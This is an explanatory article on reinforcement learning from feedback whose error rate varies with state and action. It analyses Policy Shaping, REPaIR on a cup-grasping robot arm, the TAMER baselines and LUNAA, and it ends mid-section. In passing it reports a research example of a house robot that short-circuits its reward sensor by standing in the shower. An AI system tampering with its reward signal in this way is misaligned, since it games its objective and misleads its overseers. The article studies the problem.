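# Feedback Whose Reliability Depends on State and Action

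## How feedback can be reliable in one situation and wrong in another

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using signals about how well it is doing. Those signals come from sensors, people or other programs, all of which make mistakes. Often a source is right almost every time in one kind of situation and wrong almost every time in another. A learner that has only the source's overall accuracy, say four correct labels out of five, cannot tell which kind of situation it is in.

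Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give two examples from robotics. In the first, a vision system gives a robot correct feedback on objects that stand apart, but its feedback may be wrong when the robot tries to grasp one of two objects that are too close together for the system to detect reliably. In the second, a human teacher does not know how far a robot arm's joints can turn. The teacher's judgements are sound over most of the workspace, but near the joint limits the teacher favours the short, efficient path, which takes the arm into unsafe or impossible positions. Asking the same teacher again does not help, because the teacher still does not know about the limits.

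### States, actions and kinds of feedback

The *state* is the situation the learner is in when it acts, such as the position of a gripper. The *action* is what it does there, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A *reward function* R(s,a) scores the result of taking action a in state s, and the *return* is the total reward over one *episode*, a single attempt at the task. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments with a small Pac-Man game in which the learner earned 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for finishing them all, and lost 1 point for each unit of time and 500 for losing the game. Researchers call such a set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

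Rewards of this sort are easy to write down but slow to learn from, since the large ones come only at the end. A *feedback source* adds guidance along the way, which can take several forms. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, distinguish evaluative feedback, which concerns an action the robot has already performed, from instruction, which tells the robot what to do in its current state. Instruction is also called advice. A teacher can also demonstrate the task, or compare two clips of behaviour and pick the better one, which yields a *preference label*. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, a multiple-choice hint about how to improve an action. Such a hint carries more information than a score alone, and the teacher can give it without knowing the best action.

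The effect of a mistake depends on whether the feedback is advice or an evaluation. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that a robot given wrong advice in a new state acts on it. With an evaluation, the robot can compare the label with the reward that followed before setting how much weight to give the label.

### Correct feedback, given feedback and the link between them

Let F\*(s,a) stand for the correct feedback on action a in state s, and F(s,a) for the feedback the learner actually receives. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues define correct feedback by its effect: it gives better actions higher values, so that a learner guided by it arrives at the best policy for the reward function. If the labels are only +1 and −1, then F\* is +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one. A *corruption function* Γ turns correct feedback into given feedback:

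F(s,a) = Γ(F\*(s,a)).

They adapted the idea from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who applied it to the reward itself in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and gave the function a subscript for the state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into the maximum, 1, in the shower state, and returns the true reward unchanged in an ordinary state. To describe the teacher who is wrong only near the joint limits, Γ needs a similar subscript for both state and action, because a function of the label alone would treat every correct +1 the same way wherever it occurred.

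For two-valued labels, one probability per state and action is enough to describe the errors in the feedback. This *error rate*, ε(s,a), is the probability that F(s,a) differs from F\*(s,a). A *constant error* has the same ε everywhere, while a *state-dependent error* has an ε that varies with the state, the action or both. *Trust* is the learner's own estimate of how likely the feedback is to be correct. Problems arise when the learner uses a single trust value for feedback whose error rate varies.

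### One trust number for the whole source

Policy Shaping, the method of Griffith and colleagues, shows in one line how such a number works. A teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong". For each pair of state and action the learner keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. A constant C between 0 and 1 stands for the probability that any single label is correct. The probability that the action is good is then

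C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ).

This is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1−C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor. At C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so the probability that the action is good is 80% when "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by one, 94% when they do so by two, and 98.5% by three. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1 and the labels have no effect. Below 0.5, the learner treats a "right" label as evidence that the action is bad, and the reverse. The learner then multiplies this probability by the one it has formed from its own experience of reward, and chooses actions according to the product.

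The formula assumes, as Griffith and colleagues state, that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise in the channel between teacher and learner causes the errors. They argue that, under this assumption, the labels will eventually be enough to pick the best action with probability 1, as long as some feedback keeps coming and C is not exactly 0.5. Their experiments used a simulated teacher whose error rate they could set. On a scale where zero is the same learner without feedback, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when every action got a correct label, and 0.13 when half the actions got a label and 80% of the labels were correct. In a small version of the game Frogger, the two scores were 0.45 and 0.22. The method therefore still gains something from imperfect feedback. But the simulated teacher had the same consistency throughout the game, so the experiments do not test a teacher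 whose errors all occur in the same states. Griffith and colleagues concede that a static C may be insufficient for learning from real people.

Δ already varies by state and action, but C does not. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on the same rule, with labels counted separately for every state-action pair. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates each trainer's consistency during learning instead of fixing it in advance, but averages it over all states. It mentions separate estimates for groups of states as a possible extension. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust value for each expert to handle reliable, noisy and adversarial experts differently. None of these three categories fits a teacher who is an expert in one half of the task and unwittingly adversarial in the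 other.

Another common scheme changes trust only with time. In two methods that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use for comparison, the learner either follows the human's feedback with probability p or adds the feedback to its own action values with weight w, and both p and w shrink during training. This is reasonable because feedback is most useful before the learner has its own experience. But the schedule discounts good and bad feedback at the same rate, and early in training it gives full weight to the teacher's wrong judgements near the joint limits.

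### Why repeated labels cure one kind of error and not the other

Suppose a learner visits all states equally often, and two sources of feedback are each right 80% of the time. Each label from source A has a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of the state or the earlier labels. Source B is always right in 80% of states and always wrong in the other 20%. With one label per state, the two sources are equally good.

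Suppose the learner now collects 11 labels on the same action and goes by the majority. For source A, the majority is wrong only if at least six of the 11 independent labels are wrong, which has a probability of about 1.2%. For source B, all 11 labels are wrong together in a bad state, so the majority is wrong in 20% of states, the same as with a single label, and collecting more labels would not lower that rate.

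Policy Shaping makes matters worse here because repeated wrong labels increase its confidence in the wrong action. Suppose a bad action in one of source B's bad states has received five "right" labels. With C = 0.8 and Δ = 5, the odds are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, so the learner assigns a 99.9% probability to the bad action being right. After 11 labels, the probability it assigns to the action being wrong is about one in four million. If the good action in that state has meanwhile received five "wrong" labels, the feedback favours the bad action over the good one by 1,024 to 1. The learner's own experience of reward has to outweigh that, but this experience accumulates slowly because the learner now seldom tries the good action.

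The value C = 0.8 was correct on average, but the assumption that errors are independent from one label to the next was false. The labels contain some evidence of this. Source A would produce 11 correct labels in a row only about 9% of the time, whereas source B's labels agree in every state. A careful learner could notice that the labels agree too often for a source with 20% random error, but it still could not tell which states are the bad ones, since 11 wrong labels look the same as 11 right ones. A learner that estimated C from how well the labels agree with each other would do even worse, because its estimate would settle near 1 and it would trust source B completely.

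A condition used in statistical work on mislabelled data separates the two sources. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every case x, the probability of mislabelling a positive and the probability of mislabelling a negative add up to less than 1. This keeps the label informative about each case, not just accurate on average. Source B fails the condition because both probabilities are 1 in its bad states, even though each averages only 0.2 across all states.

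### How uneven errors can reverse a ranking

A feedback source can mislead a learner even if it is right more often than wrong in every state. This happens when the learner adds up the labels along a path, for example by treating them as reward.

With labels of +1 and −1, a label equals F\* with probability 1−ε and −F\* with probability ε, so its expected value is (1−ε)F\* − εF\* = (1−2ε)F\*. A constant ε of 0.2 shrinks every expected label to 0.6 of its correct size. All totals shrink by the same factor, so the best path stays the best. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the corresponding result for classifiers, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. If a fraction η of labels is flipped at random, a classifier with true error R differs from the labels at the rate η + R(1−2η), so the noise doesn't change the ordering of classifiers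 for any η below one half. However, the number of examples the guarantee requires grows as 1/(1−2η)², which is nearly three times as many as with clean labels at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

The additive η in that expression doesn't change the ranking of classifiers, since it is the same for all of them. It can change the ranking of paths that differ in length. If a source marks good steps 1 and bad steps 0, random flips add ε to the expected total at every step, so a long, poor path can score higher than a short, good one. In general, a constant ε below 0.5 preserves the ranking of paths of equal length.

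When ε varies, the ranking of two paths can reverse even if they are equally long. Path A below has three good steps in a region where the source is unreliable, perhaps because something blocks the camera's view. Path B has two good steps in plain view and one bad step in the unreliable region.

| Path | Correct total | Expected total if ε = 0.2 everywhere | Expected total if ε varies |
|---|---|---|---|
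| A: three good steps, each at ε = 0.4 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| B: two good steps at ε = 0.05, one bad step at ε = 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 |

The learner ranks path B higher, although it is the worse path. The feedback gives path A little credit for its good steps and path B almost no penalty for its bad one. Since these totals are expected values, further episodes only bring the learner's estimates closer to 0.6 and 1.6.

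The learner can correct for these errors in two ways, both of which require knowing where the source is unreliable. It can take a majority vote at each step before adding up the results, which works because every ε in the table is below 0.5. At ε = 0.05, a single label is right 95% of the time. At ε = 0.4, a majority vote needs between sixty and seventy labels to reach the same accuracy, so the learner has to know which steps need that many. Alternatively, it can divide each label by 1−2ε(s,a), which restores the correct totals of 3 and 1 on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) developed a correction of this type for noisy rewards, which allows separate error rates for good outcomes, e₊, and bad outcomes, e₋, and divides by 1−e₊−e₋. The corrected rewards raised a standard learning algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error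 rate of 10%, and by 80.8% at 30%.

Their model assumes "state-independent flipping error rates", and the correction depends on that assumption. In the table, dividing every label by the same 0.6 would still leave path B ahead. Their method for estimating the rates has the same limit. The learner observes the reward for one state and action many times, infers the true value from those observations, and then counts how often single observations differ from it. Source B's observations never differ from their majority, so this procedure would find no errors.

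Image classification also provides evidence that the distribution of errors matters as well as their number. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) progressively degraded images with blur, noise and similar damage, and had a pool of classifiers label the results. The wrong labels were concentrated on images that had become ambiguous; for example, a handwritten 4 whose open top had filled in was mistaken for a 9. Two well-known methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these data in ways that did not appear at comparable noise levels when the errors came from fallible raters. Labelling images involves no paths or returns, so the finding supports the general point but not the particular reversal in the table.

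### What the error rate can depend on

Some errors depend only on the state. Poor light makes feedback from a camera less reliable whatever the robot does. A teacher's competence can also vary by state. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) compared artificial trainers and found that specialised ones performed the task better but had learned little about states outside their own policy. These gaps matter because even a small share of bad advice considerably harmed learning.

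Errors in feedback can also depend only on the action. If the switch that detects whether a gripper has closed is worn, feedback on closing the gripper is unreliable in every state, but feedback on moving the arm is not affected.

In the two opening examples, the reliability of the feedback depends on both state and action. The teacher who does not know the joint limits misjudges an action only when the arm is near a limit and the action would carry it past. The teacher labels the same movement correctly in the middle of the workspace, and other movements correctly near the limit. A source stuck on "right", like the short-circuited sensor in the shower, also depends on both, though its fault seems to depend only on the state. It labels every good action correctly and every bad action incorrectly, so someone who checked it only while the robot was behaving well would find no errors.

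Finally, ε can change with time while state and action stay the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) tested this by having people train a virtual dog with pre-programmed behaviour. The dog behaved badly, tolerably or well for two episodes, depending on the group, and all three groups then judged the same step at the start of the last episode. Those who had watched the bad dog judged that step differently from the other two groups. If people grade improvement in this way, a label reflects the dog's history as well as the action, and no fixed F(s,a) describes it. Trainers also give less feedback as learning goes on, whether from fatigue or because they see less to correct. A trust value that declines on a schedule suits a source that deteriorates at about the same pace across the whole task, but it doesn't address errors confined to one part of the task.

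Without further information, a learner cannot tell from the feedback which of these patterns is present. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards between 0 and 1. Any world with a true reward and a corruption function has a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption function undoes that change before applying the original corruption. The learner observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds, but its true rewards in the two always add up to the same total, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. No policy can therefore bring its worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible policy. The robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes has no reason, from its observations alone, to think the cake reward is more genuine than the shower reward.

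The theorem allows any corruption function, but designers can usually rule some out. The learner needs a *trusted reference*, which is information it can assume is correct and compare the feedback with. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues assume that the reward function is correct and only the feedback is in doubt. Their REPaIR algorithm uses each episode's return to evaluate the labels the robot received during that episode.

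## A robot arm that hides the cup from its own camera

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) on a physical robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The gripper moved above a table on a 4-by-4 grid. At each step, the robot could move one cell in any of four directions, or reach down and grasp. It gained 100 points for a successful grasp and lost 10 for a failed one, and either ended the episode. The episode also ended, with a loss of 10 points, if the robot took 16 actions without grasping. The robot lost 1 point for each action that didn't end the episode.

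The reward depended on whether the gripper's fingers closed completely. If they did, they had missed the cup, and if something stopped them, they were holding it. A blocked camera cannot corrupt this signal, but the robot gets it at most once per episode, when it tries to grasp. To guide the steps in between, a vision system located the cup relative to the gripper and returned a label of +1 when the gripper moved closer and −1 otherwise.

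The arm sometimes came between the camera and the cup. In an initial test, the gripper hid the cup completely in four of the 16 positions and partly in another two. When the vision system found no cup, it could not register any approach, so even a correct move could get a negative label. When the gripper covered part of the cup, the system could misjudge the cup's location. Movement, changes in the light and different arm positions caused further errors.

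### Where the wrong labels fall

A vision system that has lost the cup returns −1 whatever the robot does. Suppose the label depends only on the view from the robot's current position. In a fully blocked position, the error rate ε(s,a) is then 1 for actions that lead toward the cup and 0 for all others. Leaving aside the partly blocked positions, if two of the five actions in each fully blocked position lead toward the cup, 8 of the 80 combinations of position and action get a wrong label. The camera is then 90% accurate across all combinations, but all 8 errors fall on moves the robot needs to reach the cup from the fully blocked positions.

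Policy Shaping uses a single consistency value C, so it cannot account for this. Every action in a blocked position gets negative labels, so the action the robot takes most often collects the most of them. Once the reward starts to favour the correct move, the robot takes it more often, and the labels then count against it more heavily.

Complete occlusion has a simple remedy that needs no learning algorithm. The vision system could give no label when it finds no cup, and the robot would then rely on its own experience of reward in those four positions. Partial occlusion is harder because the system does report a cup, but in the wrong place. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that earlier methods for detecting unreliable sensors compare several sensors, which a robot in everyday use may not have. REPaIR needs only one source of feedback and a correct reward.

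### How REPaIR turns returns into trust

During an episode, the robot records each step as an entry (s, a, f), consisting of its position, its action and the label it received. At the end it adds up the rewards. For each entry in the episode, it compares this return with the highest return it has stored for the same entry, and replaces the stored value if the new one is higher. It then rescales the stored value R_max:

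x = (R_max of the entry − lowest R_max of any entry) / (highest R_max of any entry − lowest R_max of any entry)

The trust in a positive label is x, and the trust in a negative label is 1 − x. The reasoning is that an action from one of the best episodes so far cannot have been a disaster, so a positive label on it is believable and a negative one is suspect.

REPaIR compares a label's trust with two thresholds, t_min and t_max, which were 0.0 and 0.95 on the robot. It keeps the label if the trust is at or above t_max, reverses its sign if the trust is at or below t_min, and replaces it with 0 if the trust is in between. It then passes the resulting label to the base algorithm, which was Policy Shaping on the robot. A label of 0 does not change Policy Shaping's count of positive minus negative labels.

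In the cup task, three moves and a successful grasp return 97, while 15 moves and a failed grasp return −25. If these are the highest and lowest stored values, the scale spans 122 points. Suppose a correct move receives a negative label while the camera's view is blocked, and the best episode containing that move returned 95. Then x = (95 + 25)/122 = 0.984, and the trust in the negative label is 0.016. This is too low for REPaIR to keep the label, so it discards it. REPaIR would invert the label only if the trust were exactly 0, which requires the move to have been part of an episode that returned 97.

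| Label | Best return stored for the entry | Trust | What REPaIR does on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97: success after three moves | 1.000 | keeps it |
| Positive | 90: success after ten moves | 0.943 | discards it |
| Positive | −25: failure after 15 moves | 0.000 | inverts it |
| Negative | 97: success after three moves | 0.000 | inverts it |
| Negative | 95: success after five moves | 0.016 | discards it |
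| Negative | −10: failed grasp as the first action | 0.877 | discards it |
| Negative | −19: failed grasp after nine moves | 0.951 | keeps it |

Every successful episode returns at least 85, because the robot can make at most 15 moves before the grasp, and every failure returns −10 or less. On the scale above, x is therefore over 0.90 for any action that has ever been part of a success and under 0.13 for any other action. In this task, the trust value is close to a yes-or-no record of whether the action has ever preceded a successful grasp, although it looks continuous.

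The published description says that the highest return is stored separately for each combination of position, action and label, but the trust formula looks it up by position and action alone, so it is unclear whether the two labels share a record. This matters if the same action sometimes gets a positive label and sometimes a negative one, for example because the light has changed. If the records are separate, the trust in each label depends on the episodes in which that label occurred, whereas if the record is shared, the trust in the two labels always adds up to 1. The figures in the table are correct under either reading, as long as each action has always received the same label.

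### Before the first successful grasp

After a single episode the trust formula is undefined, because the highest and lowest stored returns are equal and the denominator is zero. From then until the first success, the scale runs from the worst failure to the mildest one. The case below follows from the rule, but Kessler Faulkner and colleagues do not report observing it.

In its first episode, the robot wanders for 15 moves and then misses the cup, for a return of −25. In its second, it grasps immediately in the wrong position, for a return of −10. Suppose the vision system correctly gives this second grasp a negative label. Because −10 is the highest return so far, x is 1 and trust in the label is 0. REPaIR therefore inverts the label, and Policy Shaping receives a positive label for a failed grasp. REPaIR can also turn a correct move's positive label negative if the move occurs only in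 episodes that return −25, because trust in that label is then also 0.

The reward limits the damage from the first of these errors. The robot immediately loses 10 points for the failed grasp, and its own action values reflect that loss. But it loses 1 point for any move, whether toward the cup or away from it, so the immediate reward gives no evidence against an inverted label on a move. That error can also last, because the algorithm recomputes trust only for entries that occur in the episode just finished. If an inverted label makes the robot avoid a good move, it rarely repeats the entry that would correct the error.

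Extra feedback is most useful before the first success, but at that stage the reward contains almost no information about where the cup is, and REPaIR takes its trust values from that reward. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that no ground truth for the feedback exists until the robot has learned the value function, and that by then it no longer needs to revise the feedback. REPaIR can only help after the first few successes and before the robot has learned the task from reward alone.

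### A bad step that the robot later made good

REPaIR stores the highest return for each entry rather than the average. This makes sense early in training, when most episodes fail for reasons that have little to do with any one step, so an average would give a low score to nearly every action, including the good ones. The highest return is also easy to update, and a later mistake elsewhere in the episode cannot lower it.

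However, a successful episode can include actions that did not contribute to the success. Suppose the robot steps away from the cup, correctly receives a negative label, steps back and then succeeds. The detour lowers the episode's return from 97 to 95. The trust in the correct label is 0.016, the same as for the wrong label on the blocked move in the earlier example. At this stage REPaIR cannot tell the two labels apart, so it discards both.

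If the robot always starts in the same place, more episodes can separate the blocked move from the step away from the cup. Only the blocked move lies on a shortest path, so only it can eventually be part of an episode that returns 97. A t_min of exactly 0 suits this situation, because REPaIR then inverts negative labels only on the best path it has found and discards those on detours. If the starting position varies, the comparison is less fair, because a correct move on a path that starts far from the cup may never be part of a 97-point episode, even though it is the best move available in its position.

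Taking the maximum also causes a problem when a poor action occasionally succeeds by luck, because one lucky episode sets a high stored return that later failures do not lower. A stored return can also become outdated if somebody moves the cup during training. The robot's state in this task is only the position of its gripper, so the stored 97 stays attached to moves that led to the cup's old place. Moving the cup would also change the positions in which the arm blocks the camera's view.

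### The simulated task and the TAMER baselines

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran their larger experiment in simulation, where they could set the quality of the feedback. An agent with 16 objects had to put four of them into one bin and two into another, placing or removing one at a time, and then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending the task with the right numbers, lost 10 for ending it with the wrong numbers, and lost 1 for every other action. An episode also ended, with a loss of 10 points, if it reached 100 actions. Perfect feedback was positive for any action that brought a bin closer to its target number and for ending the task at the right time, and negative for everything else. They randomly chose 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the states to have correct feedback, and gave wrong feedback in the rest.

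They combined REPaIR with three base algorithms. One was Policy Shaping, and the other two came from TAMER+RL. Knox and Stone developed TAMER+RL in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) to let an agent use both a trainer's feedback and a reward. TAMER (Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns to predict the score a trainer would give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone expected the two signals to complement each other, because a trainer can judge at once whether a move will be good in the long run but makes mistakes, while the reward is correct by definition but arrives late and seldom.

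Knox and Stone compared eight ways of combining a trainer's model with reinforcement learning on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents on the task, and the comparison used the best of the resulting models and one of roughly average quality. The method that earned the most total reward added the model's predicted score, with weight w, to the agent's own action values, but only when choosing an action. The runner-up followed the trainer's model with probability p. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues call the first method TAMER-W and the second TAMER-P.

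Knox and Stone also found that the starting values mattered. In a task where each step gave a reward of −1, actions that all started with a value of 0 could only lose value with experience. The agent tried the actions the trainer favoured first, so their values soon fell below those of the untried actions. Starting from low values removed this effect, and almost all of the combinations that beat plain reinforcement learning after 500 episodes still beat it when it had 1,000 episodes.

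Knox and Stone multiplied w or p by 0.98 after each episode so that the reward would determine the final policy. This leaves about 13% of the original influence after 100 episodes. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reduced w and p by only 0.01% per episode, which leaves 99%. Without REPaIR, wrong labels therefore kept influencing their versions of TAMER-P and TAMER-W at almost full strength until the end of the experiment. With the faster decay, these baselines would probably have recovered better from poor feedback, and REPaIR's lead over them might have been smaller.

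### What the percentages count

With REPaIR, the trust parameter of the base algorithm (C, w or p) started at 0.8 in every condition. Without REPaIR, the experimenters tried ten values, which for Policy Shaping ranged from almost complete distrust to almost complete trust. These represent the guesses a designer might make without knowing the quality of the feedback. Each condition had 30 trials of 100 episodes, and the score was the area under the learning curve, roughly the total reward over all episodes. The table gives the number of parameter values, out of ten, for which the version with REPaIR scored significantly higher, about the same, or significantly lower.

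| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P: higher / same / lower | TAMER-W: higher / same / lower | Policy Shaping: higher / same / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

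Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR matched or improved performance in 83.33% of the feedback quality settings for TAMER-P and TAMER-W, and in 100% for Policy Shaping. These are the percentages of table rows in which REPaIR did at least as well as the base algorithm for most of the ten parameter values. Five of the six rows meet this criterion for each TAMER method, and all six do for Policy Shaping. The percentages don't measure how much performance improved or what share of runs improved. For TAMER-P, the rows for 60% and 80% are included even though REPaIR did better than the base algorithm at none of the ten values and worse at four. Across the 180 individual comparisons, REPaIR scored significantly higher in 93, significantly lower in 45, and about the same in 42.

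REPaIR beat the most baseline versions, 28 of 30, when 40% of states had correct feedback. A single trust value helps little with such a source, because trusting the feedback is wrong in 60% of states and inverting it is wrong in the other 40%. But a baseline can lose because it followed bad feedback, so beating it doesn't show that REPaIR learned anything from that feedback. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also compared REPaIR with Q-learning, the underlying algorithm, which learns from the reward alone. They report an advantage over Q-learning at 60%, 80% and 100% correct feedback with Policy Shaping and TAMER-W, but only at 80% and 100% with TAMER-P. They report none at 40% or below, so a designer who expected feedback that poor could have switched it off. Even at 0%, where inverting every label would have produced perfect feedback, REPaIR's inversions gave no reported gain over ignoring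 the labels.

With perfect feedback, REPaIR did worse than half of the TAMER-P values and six of the ten TAMER-W values. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that a learner with high trust takes full advantage of a perfect source, and they regard the loss as a trade-off for the gains elsewhere. REPaIR's thresholds may explain part of the loss. Suppose the agent puts a fifth object into the first bin, gets a correct negative label, takes the object out and finishes the task. It scores 92, against 94 for a perfect run. Once the stored returns range from about −110 to 94, the trust in that negative label is about 0.01. This is below the t_min of 0.05 used for TAMER-P and Policy Shaping, so REPaIR would turn the correct label into a positive one. It would do the same in a run with as many as ten wasted actions.

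Inversion cannot be the whole explanation, because TAMER-W had a t_min of 0 and lost more often. But its t_max was 0.95. On the same scale, REPaIR would discard almost every negative label except those on actions that had appeared only in episodes close to the 100-action limit. A learner with perfect feedback would then lose most of its correct negative labels.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that the thresholds are easier to set than a trust parameter, because they depend on the task and the base algorithm but not on how much of the feedback is wrong. However, the thresholds can differ greatly between tasks. With Policy Shaping, they were 0.05 and 0.35 in the simulation but 0.0 and 0.95 on the robot. Under the simulation's thresholds, the robot would have inverted the negative label on the 95-point move instead of discarding it. Once it had succeeded a few times, it would also have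 kept a correct negative label on a failed first-action grasp, which its own thresholds would discard because the label's trust is only 0.877. A designer without trial runs to learn from would have to guess two thresholds instead of one trust parameter.

The simulated errors also differ from those of a blocked camera. The experimenters scattered the bad states at random, so an agent in a bad state often had a reliable state next to it. An arm is more likely to hide the cup from a group of neighbouring positions, so the robot may have to take several steps in a row without a reliable label. A bad state in the simulation also gave wrong feedback on good and bad actions alike, so reversing all its labels would have corrected them. In a blocked position, the negative labels on bad moves are right, so reversing every label would correct those on good moves but make those on bad moves wrong.

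### The result on the robot

Therefore, only the physical experiment tests occlusion. Each method had five runs of 40 episodes. The area under the learning curve averaged 1788.3 for Policy Shaping with REPaIR, 1680.2 for Policy Shaping at C = 0.8, and 1026.7 for Policy Shaping at C = 0.2. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). If the three methods were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 44% of such experiments.

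REPaIR leads Policy Shaping with C = 0.8 by 108 points. Turning a failure into a success adds a little over 100 points, so this lead amounts to about one more successful grasp in 40 episodes. The lead over C = 0.2 is much larger, but that setting is a weak baseline because Policy Shaping then treats every label as its opposite, even though the cup was clearly visible in ten of the 16 positions in the initial test.

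The comparison also left out Q-learning without feedback, so it cannot show whether the camera's labels helped the robot at all, with or without REPaIR. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues conclude only that a physical robot can learn the task from filtered labels and that the averages fall in the same order as in the simulation. The data support this conclusion, but they do not establish that REPaIR corrects for occlusion better than a well-chosen constant.

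### Tasks without a correct reward or a small table of states

The cup task suits REPaIR because the fingers provide a correct reward that does not depend on the camera. Many tasks have no such signal, and the impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues rules out a general solution without some trusted reference. Later methods relax this requirement by making other assumptions. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) filters noisy feedback without access to a reward function, and learned in three domains from teachers with up to 40% noise. Most labels are still correct at that overall rate, but in a fully blocked position the labels on all the useful moves are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) allows both the corrections and the reward to be flawed. A person reviews short segments of the agent's behaviour and suggests better actions, which may be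 suboptimal, while the agent also learns from a reward that only approximates the real goal. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated highway driving.

REPaIR also needs a task with few enough states and actions to list in a table. The robot had 80 combinations of position and action, and the bin task has 153 possible states. A stored maximum is informative about a label only if the same entry occurs in several episodes with different outcomes. An arm that moves freely almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles, so nearly every entry would be new and hold the return of a single episode. REPaIR would then give every action in that episode the same score.

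Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, solved part of this problem for Policy Shaping. They trained a neural network to predict whether an action is good, so that feedback in one state also informs the choice of action in similar states. But their simulated errors were equally likely in every state, and they set C to the true overall accuracy. On a simulated two-jointed arm, they compared the method's average score over 100 random configurations with that of a deep Q-learning agent without feedback. The method scored 16% higher when all the labels were correct. It scored 4% higher at 75% accuracy and about 2% lower at 60%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sheidlower, Short and Moore, in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with continuous actions and tested their method in two simulated robot environments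 with programmed teachers.

The network of Wei and colleagues generalizes labels to new states, but it uses a single number for how much to trust them. A continuous version of REPaIR would have to generalize trust to new states as well. This is harder near an occlusion, because a small movement of the arm can bring the cup back into view. A model that assumes similar states have similar error rates would smooth over the boundary between hidden and visible states, giving too little weight to good labels on one side or too much to bad labels on the other.

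Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2023) returned to wrong feedback in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*. Their filter, CLEAR, uses the learning curve, which tracks how the robot's performance changes during training, to judge whether feedback is correct. In a study with human teachers it raised the share of correct feedback only from 57.5% to 65%, but in every case they tested, the learner did at least as well as one without a teacher. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, kept REPaIR's comparison with the highest return but applied it to advice instead of evaluations.

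## Teachers who advise by the wrong sorting rule

Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to advise a robot that had to lift objects and put each one into one of two boxes. The objects were orange or blue, and the boxes had labels in the same colours. The correct box depended on the object's weight, which only the robot could measure, and only after lifting it. The experimenters did not tell the participants this rule, and the matching labels suggested sorting by colour.

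Participants advised the robot by choosing its next action on a tablet: go to the object, grasp it, go to a particular box or drop the object. The robot earned 10 points for sorting an object correctly and lost 10 for sorting it wrongly. The false belief about colour did no harm while the robot was reaching and grasping, because those steps are the same under either rule. Wrong advice was more common when the robot had to choose a box. A robot with one trust value for the whole teacher would either follow the bad advice about boxes or ignore the good advice about everything else.

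### Three signals of unreliable advice

Scherf and colleagues developed LUNAA (learning from unreliable action advice), an algorithm for this problem. It keeps a separate trust value for each pair of state and advised action, which it computes from three signals, each between 0 and 1.

One signal is consistency. The robot stores up to ten of the most recent pieces of advice for each state. If N is the number stored and n is how many of them recommended a particular action, the consistency of that action is

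c = max(0, (n/N − 0.5)/0.5).

An action recommended half the time or less scores 0. One recommended eight times out of ten scores 0.6, and one recommended every time scores 1. The first advice in any state also scores 1, because there is no earlier advice to contradict it.

Another signal, o, is REPaIR's rescaled best return over the episodes in which the robot received that advice in that state. It becomes useful once the robot has found a way to earn more than it would have by following the advice.

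The remaining signal, b, measures behavioural signs of doubt. The robot times how long the person takes to choose after the options appear, and converts the response time RT into a certainty score:

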